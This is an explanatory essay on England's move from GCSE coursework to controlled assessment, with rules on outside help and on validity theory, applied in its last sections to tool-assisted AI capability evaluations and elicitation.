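# Controlled assessment and unaided performance: from GCSE coursework to AI evaluations with tools

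## From coursework to controlled assessment

Controlled assessment was supervised school work that counted towards the GCSE (General Certificate of Secondary Education). Most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take GCSEs at about 16, one in each subject, and the grades matter to colleges and employers. From 2009, controlled assessment replaced coursework, which pupils had often done partly at home. Its main purpose was to let teachers confirm that the work they marked was the pupil's own.

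### The GCSE and the reasons for coursework

Before the GCSE there were two sets of exams at 16. The O-level was for roughly the top 20% of pupils and the Certificate of Secondary Education was for the next 40%, according to Andrew Taylor's *The Birth of GCSEs* (2022). In June 1984 Sir Keith Joseph, the Education Secretary, told the House of Commons that a single system would replace both, with courses starting in autumn 1986 and the first grades, from A to G, awarded in summer 1988 (Hansard, 1984). Joseph also wanted the 20 exam boards, which write syllabuses and set papers, to combine in five groups. In August 2012 the five boards then serving England, Wales and Northern Ireland issued over 5 million GCSE results, according to the *Review of Controlled Assessment in GCSEs* (2013) by Ofqual, which has regulated exams in England since 2010.

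The boards set the written papers and employ examiners to mark them. But teachers typically set and marked coursework, and pupils did it without close supervision, according to *A review of GCSE coursework* (2006) by the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA), Ofqual's predecessor as regulator. Teachers marked against the board's criteria, and a moderator working for the board then checked a sample from each school. By custom, the school's marks stood if every sampled mark out of 100 was within six of the moderator's, as QCA's *A review of GCE and GCSE coursework arrangements* (2005) explains (GCE here means A-levels, the exams at 18). The boards therefore routinely checked whether marks were too generous, but they relied mostly on a declaration by the teacher and the pupil to establish that the pupil had done the work.

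The argument for accepting that risk was about validity, meaning how well a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. A written exam lasts two or three hours at most, and pupils sit it alone and in silence. QCA pointed out that such an exam gives poor evidence of some abilities a subject may be meant to teach, such as playing in an orchestra, making a table, designing a scientific investigation or carrying out a long literature search. Some of these take more time than an exam allows, and others require the examiner to watch the work as it happens. Extended writing was another example, with a typical history folder holding two assignments that totalled 2,500 to 3,000 words.

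The Secondary Examinations Council, which supervised the new exams, made the same case in the mid-1980s. Victoria Crisp, in *A review of literature regarding the validity of coursework* (2008), quotes its aim of "making what is important measurable rather than of making what is measurable important". The council also expected coursework to improve teaching. It hoped that pupils would learn to plan, research and think critically, and that work on realistic tasks over a longer period would motivate them.

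By 2006, nine-tenths of GCSEs had a coursework component, compulsory or optional. In the most popular syllabuses, coursework carried 20% of the marks in mathematics, 25% in history and geography, 40% in English, and 60% in art and in design and technology. In the early 1990s, about two-thirds of all 16-year-olds had taken English through syllabuses with no exam.

### The 20% proposal of 1991

The Prime Minister, John Major, made the first serious attempt to limit coursework on 3 July 1991, in a speech to the Centre for Policy Studies, a right-wing think tank. He complained that there was "far too much course work, project work and teacher assessment in GCSE" (*Mr Major's Speech on Education to Centre for Policy Studies*, 1991). He wanted a mainly written exam with outside markers, and was "attracted to the idea" of a 20% ceiling on coursework in most subjects.

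Major had expressed a preference, but later accounts make it sound firmer. Tes, in *A controversy that lasted 20 years*, says he ordered the boards to apply the limit. An adviser to the Education Secretary then recommended up to 40% for some subjects. Tes gives the final figure as 30%, with 60% for technology, but English kept 40%. About three years after the speech, Sir Ron Dearing, the government's chief adviser on exams, asked for English to go up to 50%. Gillian Shephard, by then Education Secretary, refused, and The Independent, in *Major's influence stops increase in GCSE coursework*, attributed the refusal to pressure from Major.

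Ministers gave their reasons in a written answer of March 1992 (Hansard, 1992). The minister responsible, Tim Eggar, wanted to keep public confidence in the GCSE and cited three official reports, all of which stressed how hard it was to standardise the marking of coursework and moderate it properly. One of them, by the school inspectors, also called it unfair that pupils did coursework under differing conditions. Controlled assessment would eventually address this last objection. A ceiling on coursework does not, because a pupil whose father writes the history essay still gains from it when the essay is worth 25%, though by less.

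### Parents, redrafting and the internet

By the time QCA reviewed coursework in 2005, the main worry had moved from marking to authenticity, meaning whether submitted work is the candidate's own. The review drew on questionnaires from about 1,700 teachers, interviews with 460 candidates and a telephone survey of 400 parents of 14- to 16-year-olds.

Most of the parents (63%) had helped with GCSE coursework in some way. Half had given occasional advice, 39% had helped to find articles, websites or other sources, and 37% had checked spelling or grammar. QCA thought most of this help was proper, and schools encourage parents to take an interest. But 5% of the parents had drafted some of the coursework themselves, and the true figure is probably higher because parents had to admit this to an interviewer. QCA believed that some of them did not know how much help was allowed, or that their child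 could lose the qualification if they gave too much.

Help from teachers was harder to judge, because much of it was simply teaching. Teachers handed out checklists, templates and "writing frames" (outlines for pupils to fill in), which sometimes led to what QCA called "coursework cloning". Some exam board staff regarded the frames as malpractice. Many teachers commented on drafts and marked the same piece several times, treating it as an exercise until the deadline and then as an exam piece. The rules required teachers to record any help they gave an individual beyond what the whole group received, but only 15% did so. Others told QCA that they gave "as much help as conscience permitted".

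The difficulty is clearest in redrafting. A teacher's comments on a draft help the pupil learn, which was half the reason for having coursework, but they also make it harder to judge the pupil from the final version. In its 2006 review, QCA said that to keep marks accurate under these conditions, either all pupils must receive the same support, or someone must measure the support each pupil received and adjust the mark for it. QCA expected practical problems with both.

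The internet was another problem, and 93% of the candidates interviewed had it at home. QCA counted at least ten popular websites that produced coursework, some of it free and some made to order. Several candidates admitted trying to download assignments, though fewer admitted handing one in. But among the cases that came to light, collusion between candidates was three times as common as plagiarism. Earlier efforts to make coursework more uniform may also have made copying easier. Over the years, coursework had changed from a selection of a pupil's ordinary work into a set task, and Crisp notes that structured, uniform tasks are easier to plagiarise.

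Even so, QCA judged in 2005 that the benefits of coursework generally outweighed the drawbacks. It recommended clearer rules for teachers and families, better detection and a subject-by-subject review. Teachers had much less difficulty vouching for coursework when pupils did more than half of it under direct supervision, a finding that pointed towards controlled assessment. Some teachers had already reversed the usual routine by having pupils do the research at home and the writing in class.

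### The three principles of 2006

A year later QCA went further. The government had asked it to look again, with an eye to fairness, to the total burden on pupils and to whether coursework tested anything that an exam could not. The 2006 review covered syllabuses for teaching from September 2009 and rested on three principles:

1. The intended learning outcomes of a subject, meaning what a pupil should know, understand or be able to do, decide the form of assessment.
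2. Each outcome gets the most valid form of assessment, so that results are fair and keep public confidence.
3. The process has to be manageable.

The evidence for a crackdown on cheating was thinner than the press coverage suggested. QCA acknowledged that little research existed on authenticity in schools. In a survey of heads of department, two-thirds opposed removing coursework from their subject. When the plans came out in October 2006, the Tes article *GCSE coursework axed* reported that 82% of teachers did not think their pupils used the internet to cheat. The actual finding was weaker: 82% disagreed that their pupils made *too much use* of the internet. When asked whether the internet caused problems in authenticating coursework, 31% agreed and 63% did not.

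QCA's own monitoring was more damaging. It found that science pupils could earn reasonably high marks with model answers they found online, without understanding the concepts. Teachers appeared to manage much of the geography coursework closely, and pupils and schools could still manipulate history coursework. QCA also argued that circumstances had changed since the GCSE began, when there were no school league tables, exam grade targets or links between results and teachers' pay. Once all three were in place, teachers had a stake in the coursework marks they gave, and QCA thought this had probably made their assessment less valid. Cambridge Assessment's *Radical solutions in demanding times* later argued that help from parents and teachers was already separating coursework results from exam results before that pressure built up in the late 1990s, though the pressure could still have made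 the problem worse.

Under the first two principles, nine subject areas, including history, geography, English literature and modern languages, would be assessed by exams alone, because QCA held that exams were normally the most valid test of knowledge and understanding. Art, music, design and technology, home economics and physical education would keep assessment within the school, with stronger safeguards.

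The third principle kept the nine subjects from becoming exam-only immediately. Exam boards paid to moderate only a sample of coursework, but they paid to mark every exam script. QCA calculated that for a school with 200 English literature candidates, the board's cost would rise from the equivalent of at most 40 marking fees to 200. Nationally, the subject would produce another half a million scripts a year and need more than 1,000 extra examiners, at a time when there were only just enough. Teachers also disputed that exams could cover everything in these subjects. QCA therefore proposed controlled assessment as a compromise, in which pupils would work under supervision and the exam board would set the task, mark the work, or do both.

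Some courses already placed controls on coursework. In French, pupils had to write at least one assignment under controlled conditions, and one A-level history course let candidates research freely before writing up their work in a supervised session of up to three hours. *Improving GCSE* (2007), Ian Colwill's report for QCA, worked out how such controls might apply across the full range of subjects, and considered separately how tasks were set, carried out and marked. QCA's October 2006 announcement had expressly allowed supervised use of the internet, so pupils could still consult sources. *It's still coursework, but under teachers' gaze* (Tes, 2007) described one of QCA's examples, a history project with eight hours of web research, group discussion and museum visits, followed by four hours of planning and writing in the classroom.

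### When it began

Controlled assessment began in 2009 for some subjects and 2010 for others, and accounts give either year as its starting date. The clearest timetable is in a leaflet for school exam offices, the Welsh Assembly Government's *Changes to GCSEs and the introduction of controlled assessment for GCSEs* (2010).

| First taught | Subjects | Share of marks from controlled assessment |
|---|---|---|
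| September 2009 | Most subjects, including history, geography, modern languages and art | 25% or 60%; none in a few, such as economics and religious studies |
| September 2010 | English, English language, English literature, information and communication technology (ICT), mathematics | 60% in English, English language and ICT; 25% in English literature; none in mathematics |
| September 2011 | Sciences | 25% in most |

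English and ICT came a year late because QCA was still deciding how to test "functional skills", the practical basics the government wanted in those courses. Mathematics was delayed for the same reason, but it never had controlled assessment because QCA had already decided to remove its coursework from 2007. The science GCSE had only recently been revised, and the 2007 plans did not change it. Full-course grades from the new syllabuses first appeared in June 2011.

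Wales and Northern Ireland shared the arrangement. QCA carried out the 2005 review on behalf of the regulators in all three countries. Colwill records that QCA and the Welsh and Northern Irish regulators consulted teachers, subject associations and exam boards when working out the controls. The strictness of the controls depended on the subject and the stage of the work.

### The same problem in tests of AI

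People who test AI systems now face a version of the problem that QCA had with coursework. An AI model is a program that has learned from a large body of data to produce text, code or images on request. Many models can also use tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, which runs the code that the model writes. A model that works through a task in steps and acts through tools is called an agent, and the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory is called a harness. To compare systems, testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A good score may partly reflect the model, a page that the search engine found, the harness or a person who stepped in, much as a good coursework mark might partly reflect help from a parent or a website. Removing all outside help would show more clearly what the model can do alone, but it would also make it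 impossible to test whether the model can research a question, because the model would have nothing to search. Testers therefore have to decide when to exclude help and when using it is part of the ability they are testing.

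## How controlled assessment limited outside help

Controlled assessment allowed outside help only at some stages of a piece of work. A geography pupil could search the web and share data with classmates while gathering material, but had to write the conclusions alone, where the teacher could see them. The rules developed from a simple grid that QCA drew up in 2006 and a more detailed scale of supervision that Colwill proposed the following year.

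### QCA's eight types of assessment

QCA sorted assessments by who set the task, whether pupils worked under controlled conditions, and who marked the result. Each question had two possible answers, which gave eight types. The examples in the table come from courses running in 2006.

| Type | Task set by | Conditions | Marked by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher | Not controlled | Teacher | GCSE business studies coursework |
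| 2 | Teacher | Not controlled | Exam board | A-level history essay on a topic the pupil chose |
| 3 | Exam board | Not controlled | Teacher | GCSE mathematics coursework from a bank of tasks |
| 4 | Exam board | Not controlled | Exam board | A-level business studies assignment of 3,000 to 3,500 words |
| 5 | Teacher | Controlled | Teacher | GCSE science practical work |
| 6 | Teacher | Controlled | Exam board | A-level history assignment with supervised writing |
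| 7 | Exam board | Controlled | Teacher | GCSE art test: four weeks to prepare, then 10 supervised hours |
| 8 | Exam board | Controlled | Exam board | GCSE music listening paper of 90 minutes |

People usually used "coursework" to mean type 1, and type 8 was the external exam. For history, geography and the other subjects due to lose their coursework, QCA proposed controlled assessments of types 6 and 7, in which the teacher no longer ran the whole process.

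The grid classed conditions as either controlled or uncontrolled, but most are partly controlled. QCA classed the type 6 history assignment as controlled although nobody supervised the research and planning, so a parent could have found every source and suggested the argument.

### Colwill's scale of supervision

Colwill found that supervision was the part of coursework with the fewest controls. He described four degrees of it:

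- Under direct supervision, pupils work independently in one place with limited resources. Colwill thought this appropriate for the final version, which goes to the marker.
- Under close supervision, the teacher is in the same area and guides the work. Pupils may work in groups and use the internet. This suited planning and preparation.
- Under loose supervision, the teacher sets the conditions but may be somewhere else, for example while pupils survey a high street. Some pupils keep a log, which the teacher can check by talking to them.
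- With no supervision, pupils get a task and a deadline and do the work in their own time, often at home.

Colwill wanted to keep some unsupervised work despite the problems with authenticity, because secondary schools are supposed to produce independent learners. But he wanted it only where the task expressly called for it, and mainly for research, with the writing done in class. He also objected to calling direct supervision "exam conditions", because the phrase suggested a mini-exam in a separate room, when the work could run over several ordinary lessons, and because teachers' contracts did not include invigilation.

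A single task could combine several degrees of supervision. In one of Colwill's examples, pupils wrote a report in a foreign language about a local event or attraction. They had about half an hour of briefing under close supervision, one to two hours of research under loose supervision, three to four hours of planning under close supervision, and one to two hours of writing under direct supervision. He found a similar arrangement in New Zealand, where economics pupils had a week to collect prices from shops and then 75 minutes in class to analyse them.

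Colwill also wanted better ways to assess how pupils had reached their final product. One pilot in design and technology gave each pupil a handheld computer for about six hours. It displayed instructions on 22 linked screens and stored the pupils' drawings, photographs, notes and voice memos as they worked. The exam board marked this record, so the examiner could see how the design had developed.

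Supervision is of little use if pupils have known the question for months and have memorised somebody else's answer. Colwill therefore looked at who should set the task. If exam boards did, experienced assessors would write the tasks, results would be easier to compare between schools, and teachers would have less to prepare. But published tasks were easier to plagiarise, and pupils could copy from the year above if a task was repeated every year. Teachers also worried that a national task would not interest their pupils or suit the weaker ones.

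Tasks written by teachers were harder to copy and could use a local site. But school inspectors and the exam boards thought many teachers found them difficult to write well, and the moderator's comments on a faulty task came too late to help the first pupils who took it. Colwill recommended a bank of exam board tasks that teachers could adapt, with new ones every year if feasible.

### Three stages and three levels

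The final rules kept Colwill's separation of setting, taking and marking, and gave each stage a high, medium or limited level of control. Ofqual's *GCSE Controlled Assessment Regulations* (2014), which revised rules that QCA first issued in 2008, required control to be "as high as possible for the skills assessed" while keeping the assessment valid and manageable. The highest level was not always available, because some skills, such as fieldwork, cannot be shown in a silent classroom.

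Controlled assessment counted for 0%, 25% or 60% of the marks in each subject. In most 25% subjects, pupils produced about 2,000 words or the equivalent. In most 60% subjects, exam boards had to recommend about 45 hours, or 15 hours for each 20% of the marks. This included preparation but not teaching.

Under high control of task setting, the exam board wrote the tasks, and the school chose from a list and could adapt the task to its surroundings. Under medium control, the school could choose a board task or design its own. Under limited control, it designed its own to the board's criteria. The board had to replace a task every year if pupils might gain from seeing earlier work on it.

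For marking, high control meant that the board marked all the work. Under medium control, teachers marked it and the board moderated a sample. No subject had limited control of marking. Medium control was the norm, except for the writing tasks in foreign languages and in Welsh as a second language, which the boards marked.

In QCA's grid, geography and history became type 7 and French writing became type 6, as QCA had proposed. Art and design ended up closest to type 5, because the school both set and marked the portfolio.

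### What pupils could use at each level

Most of the rules about outside help concerned how students took the task. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), the exam boards' joint body, explained them to schools in a yearly handbook. The table follows JCQ's *Instructions for conducting controlled assessments (legacy GCSE qualifications)* (2015), though the rules for individual subjects could differ.

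| | High control | Medium control | Limited control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Every pupil in the supervisor's direct sight throughout | Enough for the teacher to confirm whose work it is | None required; pupils may work outside school |
| Notes and sources | Normally the pupil's own preparatory notes only | Normally anything available at school or online | Anything the pupil can find |
| Internet | None; no email or phones either | Normally allowed | Allowed |
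| Other pupils | No interaction | Group work may inform an individual's work | Pupils may research and prepare together |
| Teacher's advice | None of any kind | Some, at a general level | Some, at a general level |
| Storage between sessions | School keeps both the work and the notes | School keeps the work | No secure storage needed |

The rule in the last row stopped pupils from getting help with their notes between sessions. A pupil might need three lessons to write up a task under high control, with several evenings in between. If the notes went home, a parent could improve them, and the pupil could copy out the improvements under supervision the next day. Schools therefore had to collect the notes as well as the essay after each session, and pupils could add nothing to either until the next one. JCQ applied the same rule to electronic work, which could mean collecting memory sticks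 or blocking access to parts of the school network. Pupils could use their own laptops in a supervised session if the school had checked what was stored on them. Under medium control, pupils could go on researching after they had started the assessed work.

Pupils could work in groups but had to be marked individually. Everyone in a group could record the same data, but each pupil had to describe in their own words how the group obtained it and draw their own conclusions. Teachers had to record what each pupil contributed.

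JCQ expected teachers to advise pupils before the task began on sources, ways to collect and present data, analysis and how to structure the response. Teachers could also hand out a simplified version of the marking criteria. They could not supply model answers or a writing frame made for the particular task, such as a set of section headings, unless the subject's own rules allowed it. The distinction was narrow, because JCQ's examples of permitted advice on structure included chapter titles.

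Once pupils had started, a teacher under medium or limited control could usually read a draft and comment in general terms, but Ofqual ruled out detailed advice on how to change it to meet the criteria. Where drafting was one of the skills being assessed, the mark scheme had to give credit for it, and the pupil had to redraft without the teacher's help.

When a pupil needed more help than the rules allowed, the teacher had to record the help on the board's form and take it into account in the mark. Failure to do so was malpractice. The scheme used both remedies that QCA had named in 2006. High control made support equal by reducing it to nothing, and the form gave teachers a way to measure the exceptions. JCQ gave no formula for the deduction. Teachers had to choose the mark that fitted best and explain it in a note on the work.

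The rules also limited second attempts. A pupil could not redo or improve a task completed under high control, but could try a different one, reusing relevant research, if the board offered it. Under medium control, the pupil could go back and improve the same piece.

At the end, each pupil signed a declaration that the submission was "his/her own unaided work". "Unaided" meant without any help beyond what the rules allowed, since a pupil could sign after weeks of searching the web and working with classmates. The teacher also signed, to confirm that the work was solely the pupil's and had been done under the required conditions. A teacher who could not confirm this had to refuse the work and record a mark of zero.

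Who dealt with cheating also depended on the signature. If a teacher found copied material before the pupil signed, the school handled it and did not have to tell the board. After the pupil had signed, the school had to report it, and the penalties ranged from a mark of zero for the piece to disqualification from every subject.

Coursework had also depended on signatures, but under controlled assessment a teacher could base the signature on hours of work they had watched. Nobody from outside the school watched with them, because JCQ did not require external invigilators. JCQ's inspectors asked the school's exams officer to confirm that the school had a policy on controlled assessment.

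### A worked example: GCSE geography

Ofqual's *GCSE Subject Criteria for Geography* (2011) required every course to assess pupils' experience of fieldwork and to take 25% of the marks from controlled assessment. The work had to test whether pupils could identify a geographical question, plan an investigation, draw information from different sources and judge the limits of their evidence. An ordinary exam could test the last of these skills with printed data, but pupils could not do fieldwork during it.

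The board set the tasks, which changed every year. Pearson, which owns the exam board Edexcel, made each geography task valid from June of one year to May of the next. Teachers could see the whole list in advance and choose from it, but in one course Edexcel kept the task sheets from pupils until they started work.

Guidance for another course, *GCSE Geography Specification A*, allowed up to 20 hours and about 2,000 words in total, excluding fieldwork.

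| Part of the work | Time | Control | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | Additional to the 20 hours | Limited | |
| Research and notes | 4 hours | Limited | |
| Introduction, methods, sorting the data, maps and graphs | Up to 10 hours | Limited | About 800 words |
| Analysis, conclusions and evaluation | Up to 6 hours | High | About 1,200 words |

Suppose a class is studying how shoppers use a town centre. The teacher chooses the task, adapts it to the nearest town and teaches the class how to design a questionnaire. The pupils go out in groups, interview shoppers and pool the answers. For the next 14 hours they can read about shopping habits online, at school or at home, and discuss what they find. They write an introduction, explain their methods and turn the answers into maps and graphs.

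For the last six hours, pupils sat apart and used their notes to interpret their data. They could no longer go online. *Controlled Assessment Tasks*, the task sheet for pupils finishing in June 2017, told them not to communicate with other candidates about the content of their work during this period, and to attach a full list of the resources they had used, including websites. Pearson's workbook for pupils said that they could not ask the teacher or anyone else for help, and that the teacher would collect their work at the end of each lesson. It added that the teacher could teach the necessary skills beforehand, as for an exam.

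The highest level of control covered at most 30% of the hours but about 60% of the words. It applied when pupils interpreted the evidence, the part of an investigation that a helper could most easily do for them undetected. In the earlier stages, help was harder to separate from the task itself, since most surveys need several people.

Controlled assessment still left room for outside help. According to Ofqual's glossary, unsupervised work under limited control was not supposed to "contribute directly to assessable outcomes". Yet about 800 words of the pupil's report, including the explanation of the methods, came from the limited stage. Someone at home could have helped to write them, and the only safeguard was the teacher's knowledge of the pupil. The courses also differed in how long they kept pupils under high control. Edexcel's allowed five hours for analysis and conclusions and another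 three for evaluation, while Specification A allowed a maximum of six for all three.

### History and English

As in geography, controlled assessment in history counted for 25% of the marks, and the board set the task. Pupils did their research under limited control and their writing under high control. The task assessed historical enquiry and interpretation, so pupils gathered books, websites and other sources instead of field data. They could discuss these sources with other people, but each pupil had to work alone to build an argument from them. The rules were stricter in statistics, where controlled assessment also counted for 25%. Pupils had to do even their research independently, and when writing they could use only the research materials that the board specified.

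English also had stricter controls, and controlled assessment counted for much more of the grade. It originally carried 60% of the marks, which Ofqual lists as 20% each for speaking and listening, reading, and writing. By 2014 it carried 40%, because speaking and listening no longer counted towards the grade. For reading and writing, pupils prepared under medium control, one level stricter than geography and history required for research, and then produced the work under high control. They could bring in unannotated copies of the books they had studied.

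The English rules also banned dictionaries, thesauruses and programs that check spelling and grammar. In English literature, a separate GCSE, pupils could use all of these under equally high control. The difference makes sense because a spell-checker does some of what a writing test assesses, but does little to help a pupil compare two novels. The rules for Welsh as a second language fell in between. For the final version, pupils had to have access to a dictionary, which could be online, but they could not use an online grammar checker or look at their earlier drafts.

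## What a test of unaided performance measures

In measurement theory, a test's construct is the ability or knowledge it is meant to measure. How much a form of help distorts a score depends on the construct. A spell-checker, for example, would distort a score in GCSE English but barely affect one in GCSE English literature. Banning help can also distort a score.

### Messick's two threats to validity

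Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself. A high mark for a history essay written over several weeks may be good evidence that a pupil can produce such an essay with support, but weak evidence that the pupil can do it alone. Messick also identified two main threats to validity.

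He called one of them construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that people's scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Some irrelevant features make a test too hard. If a science paper uses difficult language, poor readers will lose marks on science they know. Others make it too easy for some people, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam happens to have practised the piece. Similarly, a parent who drafts part of the coursework raises the mark without improving the pupil's ability.

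The other threat is construct underrepresentation, in which the test omits an important part of the construct. A history exam without access to sources can test what pupils know and how well they argue, but not whether they can find a useful source and recognise a bad one.

Excluding help reduces the risk of irrelevant easiness, but it can leave more of the construct untested. A ban on everything from outside the classroom stops parents from helping, but also stops students from using the library. Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment, so a test designer can only choose how much of each to accept. Controlled assessment in history was one such choice, with open research followed by closed writing.

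Messick called the question of what is irrelevant a "tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas might distort a test of mathematical knowledge. But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics in the United States treated both as parts of a broader ability, "mathematical power", and a test of that ability should include both. The use of the score matters too. A science test that is hard to read is a worse measure of scientific knowledge, but it may better predict who will cope with a college science course full of reading.

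### A simple model of help

Some invented numbers show how much difference help can make. Suppose that each pupil's score is the sum of three parts:

score = ability + help + error

Error here means luck, such as a lenient marker or a bad day. Suppose also that the three parts are independent, so that able pupils get neither more nor less help than others. Their standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils differ, are 10 marks for ability, 6 for help and 4 for error. The variance of each part is its standard deviation squared, and the variances of independent parts add up:

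variance of scores = 10² + 6² + 4² = 100 + 36 + 16 = 152

Ability explains 100/152 of the variance, or 66%. If every pupil gets the same help, the variance of 36 from help disappears and ability explains 100/116, or 86%.

If every pupil gets the same help, every score rises by the same number of marks and the ranking doesn't change, however much help they get. For example, two pupils whose abilities are worth 60 and 55 marks will score 65 and 60 with five marks of help each. If only the weaker pupil gets help, worth eight marks, that pupil scores 63 and finishes ahead of the stronger one, who scores 60. Luck can also reverse a ranking, but unequal help makes a reversal much more likely. If help and error follow a bell curve, a pupil who is 10 marks more able than a classmate will still score lower about 16% of the time when help is unequal, and about 4% of the time when it is equal.

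Equal help matters when a score has to show what someone can do as well as who is better. If every pupil in the country received ten marks of help, the ranking would be right, but many pupils would get a grade that overstated their ability. Likewise, testers can tolerate help that benefits two AI models equally when they only want to compare them, but not when they want to know whether a model can do a particular task unaided.

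Setting more assignments tends to average out luck but not unequal help, because the same parent may help with all of them. Even with no error, ability would explain only 100/136 of the variance, or 74%. Messick described construct-irrelevant variance as reliable because it recurs each time. In the model, reliability (the share of the variance that would recur if pupils took a similar test) is 136/152, or 89%, when help is unequal. It falls to 86% when help is equal, even though the scores then measure ability better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, makes a related point about underrepresentation: a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of the construct.

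QCA named two remedies in 2006. In this model, giving all pupils the same support removes the variance in help. Measuring each pupil's support and adjusting the mark has the same result only if the measurement is accurate. If teachers' records captured half of the variance in help, 18 of the 36 would remain, and ability would explain 100/134, or 75%, of the variance in marks.

### Where the model fails

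Help is probably not independent of ability. Teachers may give most of their time to the weakest pupils, or the most able may have the most helpful parents. Suppose the correlation between help and ability is a modest 0.3. Ability then predicts 74% of the variance in scores, compared with 66% when there is no correlation. With a correlation of −0.3, it predicts 58%. Help that goes mainly to able pupils is unfair, but it makes the ranking a better guide to ability. Help that goes mainly to the weakest makes the ranking a worse guide, and examiners could not detect this from the spread of marks, because the total variance with a correlation of −0.3 is 116, the same as when everyone gets equal help.

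A more serious problem is that the benefit of help may depend on ability. Two pupils can have the same search engine, but the one who knows what to look for will gain more from it. Equal access then helps them unequally, and that difference is partly due to skill.

In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) gave the name "fingertip effect" to the common belief that people will use a tool well as soon as they have it. He cited considerable evidence against it. Students who wrote on word processors mainly corrected spelling, grammar and style, and hardly ever used them to reorganise a text. Experienced writers did reorganise their texts, as they had done by hand before they had word processors. Students also tended to read an article from beginning to end, when looking at the abstract and headings first would have helped them.

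Perkins's evidence suggests that a test without a tool would often rank people differently from a test with it. If the fingertip effect were real, the tool might raise everyone's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. A test that excludes the tool can also be very accurate and still measure the wrong thing, if skill with the tool belongs to the construct.

Suppose an exam board wants to measure analysis and research together. Each skill has a standard deviation of 10 marks, and pupils who are good at one are no more likely to be good at the other. A closed test measures only analysis, with the same error as before. An open test measures both skills, but its marks also reflect the unequal help pupils receive, which has a standard deviation of 6.

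| Link between analysis and research | Closed test: variance in the combined skill explained | Open test: variance in the combined skill explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 79% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 65% | 85% |

The open test does better in both rows, even when parents interfere. The closed test does less badly when the two skills are correlated, because a pupil's analysis then partly predicts the pupil's research. With the correlation at 0.5, the standard deviation of help would have to double, from 6 marks to about 12, for the closed test to become the better measure. So the case for excluding help depends on how much help varies and how much of the construct a closed test would fail to measure. Both are empirical questions, and the answers will differ between subjects.

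### Effects "with" and "of" technology

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes between effects "with" a technology, which occur while a person is using it, and effects "of" it, which remain when the person works without it. The article uses the abacus as an example. A skilled user calculates better with an abacus in hand, and may also become better at calculating without one by learning to carry out the procedure mentally.

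Under high control, a GCSE task tested what pupils could do once they no longer had their research tools. It could detect an effect "of" their earlier research, such as a better understanding of how towns grow, but not an effect "with" a search engine, because they couldn't use one while writing.

Salomon and his colleagues described two ways to judge a person who works with a tool. An assessor can judge what the person and the tool produce together, or look for the thinking that the person contributed. They saw a weakness in judging only the joint product, because the person may contribute less and less as tools improve without anyone noticing. They asked what would happen if diagnostic software became so good that a junior doctor did little more than enter the data. The patients might get excellent diagnoses, but those diagnoses would be poor evidence of the doctor's skill.

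They therefore wanted to keep testing people without tools, for two reasons. Intelligent tools were still far less common than pencil and paper. And even if the tools became that common, people would still have to think through many questions for themselves, such as what else to revise for an exam or how readers would take an argument. The first reason has weakened since 1991. The second needs different examples, because a chatbot will now answer both of those questions, though someone still has to decide whether the answer is good.

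Perkins went further in 1993, contrasting the "person-solo" with the "person-plus", the person together with the notes, tools and colleagues at hand. He saw little reason to say that a student has learned only what is in their head if they also keep well-organised notes on the Norman Conquest and can quickly find any fact in them. An engineer designing a bridge uses tables of material strengths, building regulations, design software and a team, so a test without any of these would leave out much of what engineers do. Perkins complained that schools let pupils study with books and encyclopedias but usually tested them with only pencil and paper.

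Perkins accepted that there was some reason to care what people could do alone, and that notes were not a perfect substitute for memory. His argument works best for tools that people will still have after the test. Engineers keep their design software, but few pupils whose parents help with their coursework will have that help at work. The argument also depends on the person using the tool skilfully. Salomon and colleagues described a 1988 doctoral thesis by Rachel Mintz at Tel Aviv University, in which students learned from ecological simulations. Their results were strongly related to their reported effort when the simulation was fully interactive, but their initial ability was the best predictor when it was not. Scores from the interactive version therefore partly reflected how hard students had worked with it.

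*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies both of Messick's threats to trials that compare people working with and without AI. A trial may measure only the part of a job that AI makes easier, which is underrepresentation. Or AI may raise scores by making answers longer and more fluent, which is irrelevant variance. In either case, higher scores do not show that people have become more capable in the field.

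### The case for measuring the most a system can do

One educational reason for unaided tests is that practice with a tool may leave a pupil with a lasting skill. This reason applies poorly to AI models. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so a search it makes today will not improve the answers it gives next month without search, unless its developer trains it further. Most users will also use the model with its tools.

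The main argument for testing with tools is that testing without them can understate risk. If testers want to know whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, a low score without tools is weak evidence that it couldn't, because an attacker would use tools. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommended measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of improvement. It pointed out that someone might retrain or otherwise modify a model, for instance after stealing it. Even when that is impossible, METR thought it hard to set an upper limit on what clever instructions and tools might achieve.

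Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for this work of drawing out what a system can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires it of companies that sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Their methods must carry a low risk of underestimating the model, and must match its expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. The code's examples include tools and changes to the harness. In a safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises to connect the model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance".

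Under this approach, a system may have a capability without displaying it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Success in a fair test is then good evidence of the capability, but failure is much weaker evidence, because the instructions may have been poor or a tool may have broken. Messick would have called such problems construct-irrelevant difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and lists better elicitation among its research priorities.

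A maximum score always depends on the resources used to reach it, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the developer's policy 75% for its approach to elicitation and called for more detail about the resources attackers were assumed to have. A model that succeeds after a week of expert attention might fail after an amateur's evening of work. Maximum scores can also mislead people who compare models, because a model may score higher if its testers worked harder on the harness.

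### CAISI's test for contamination

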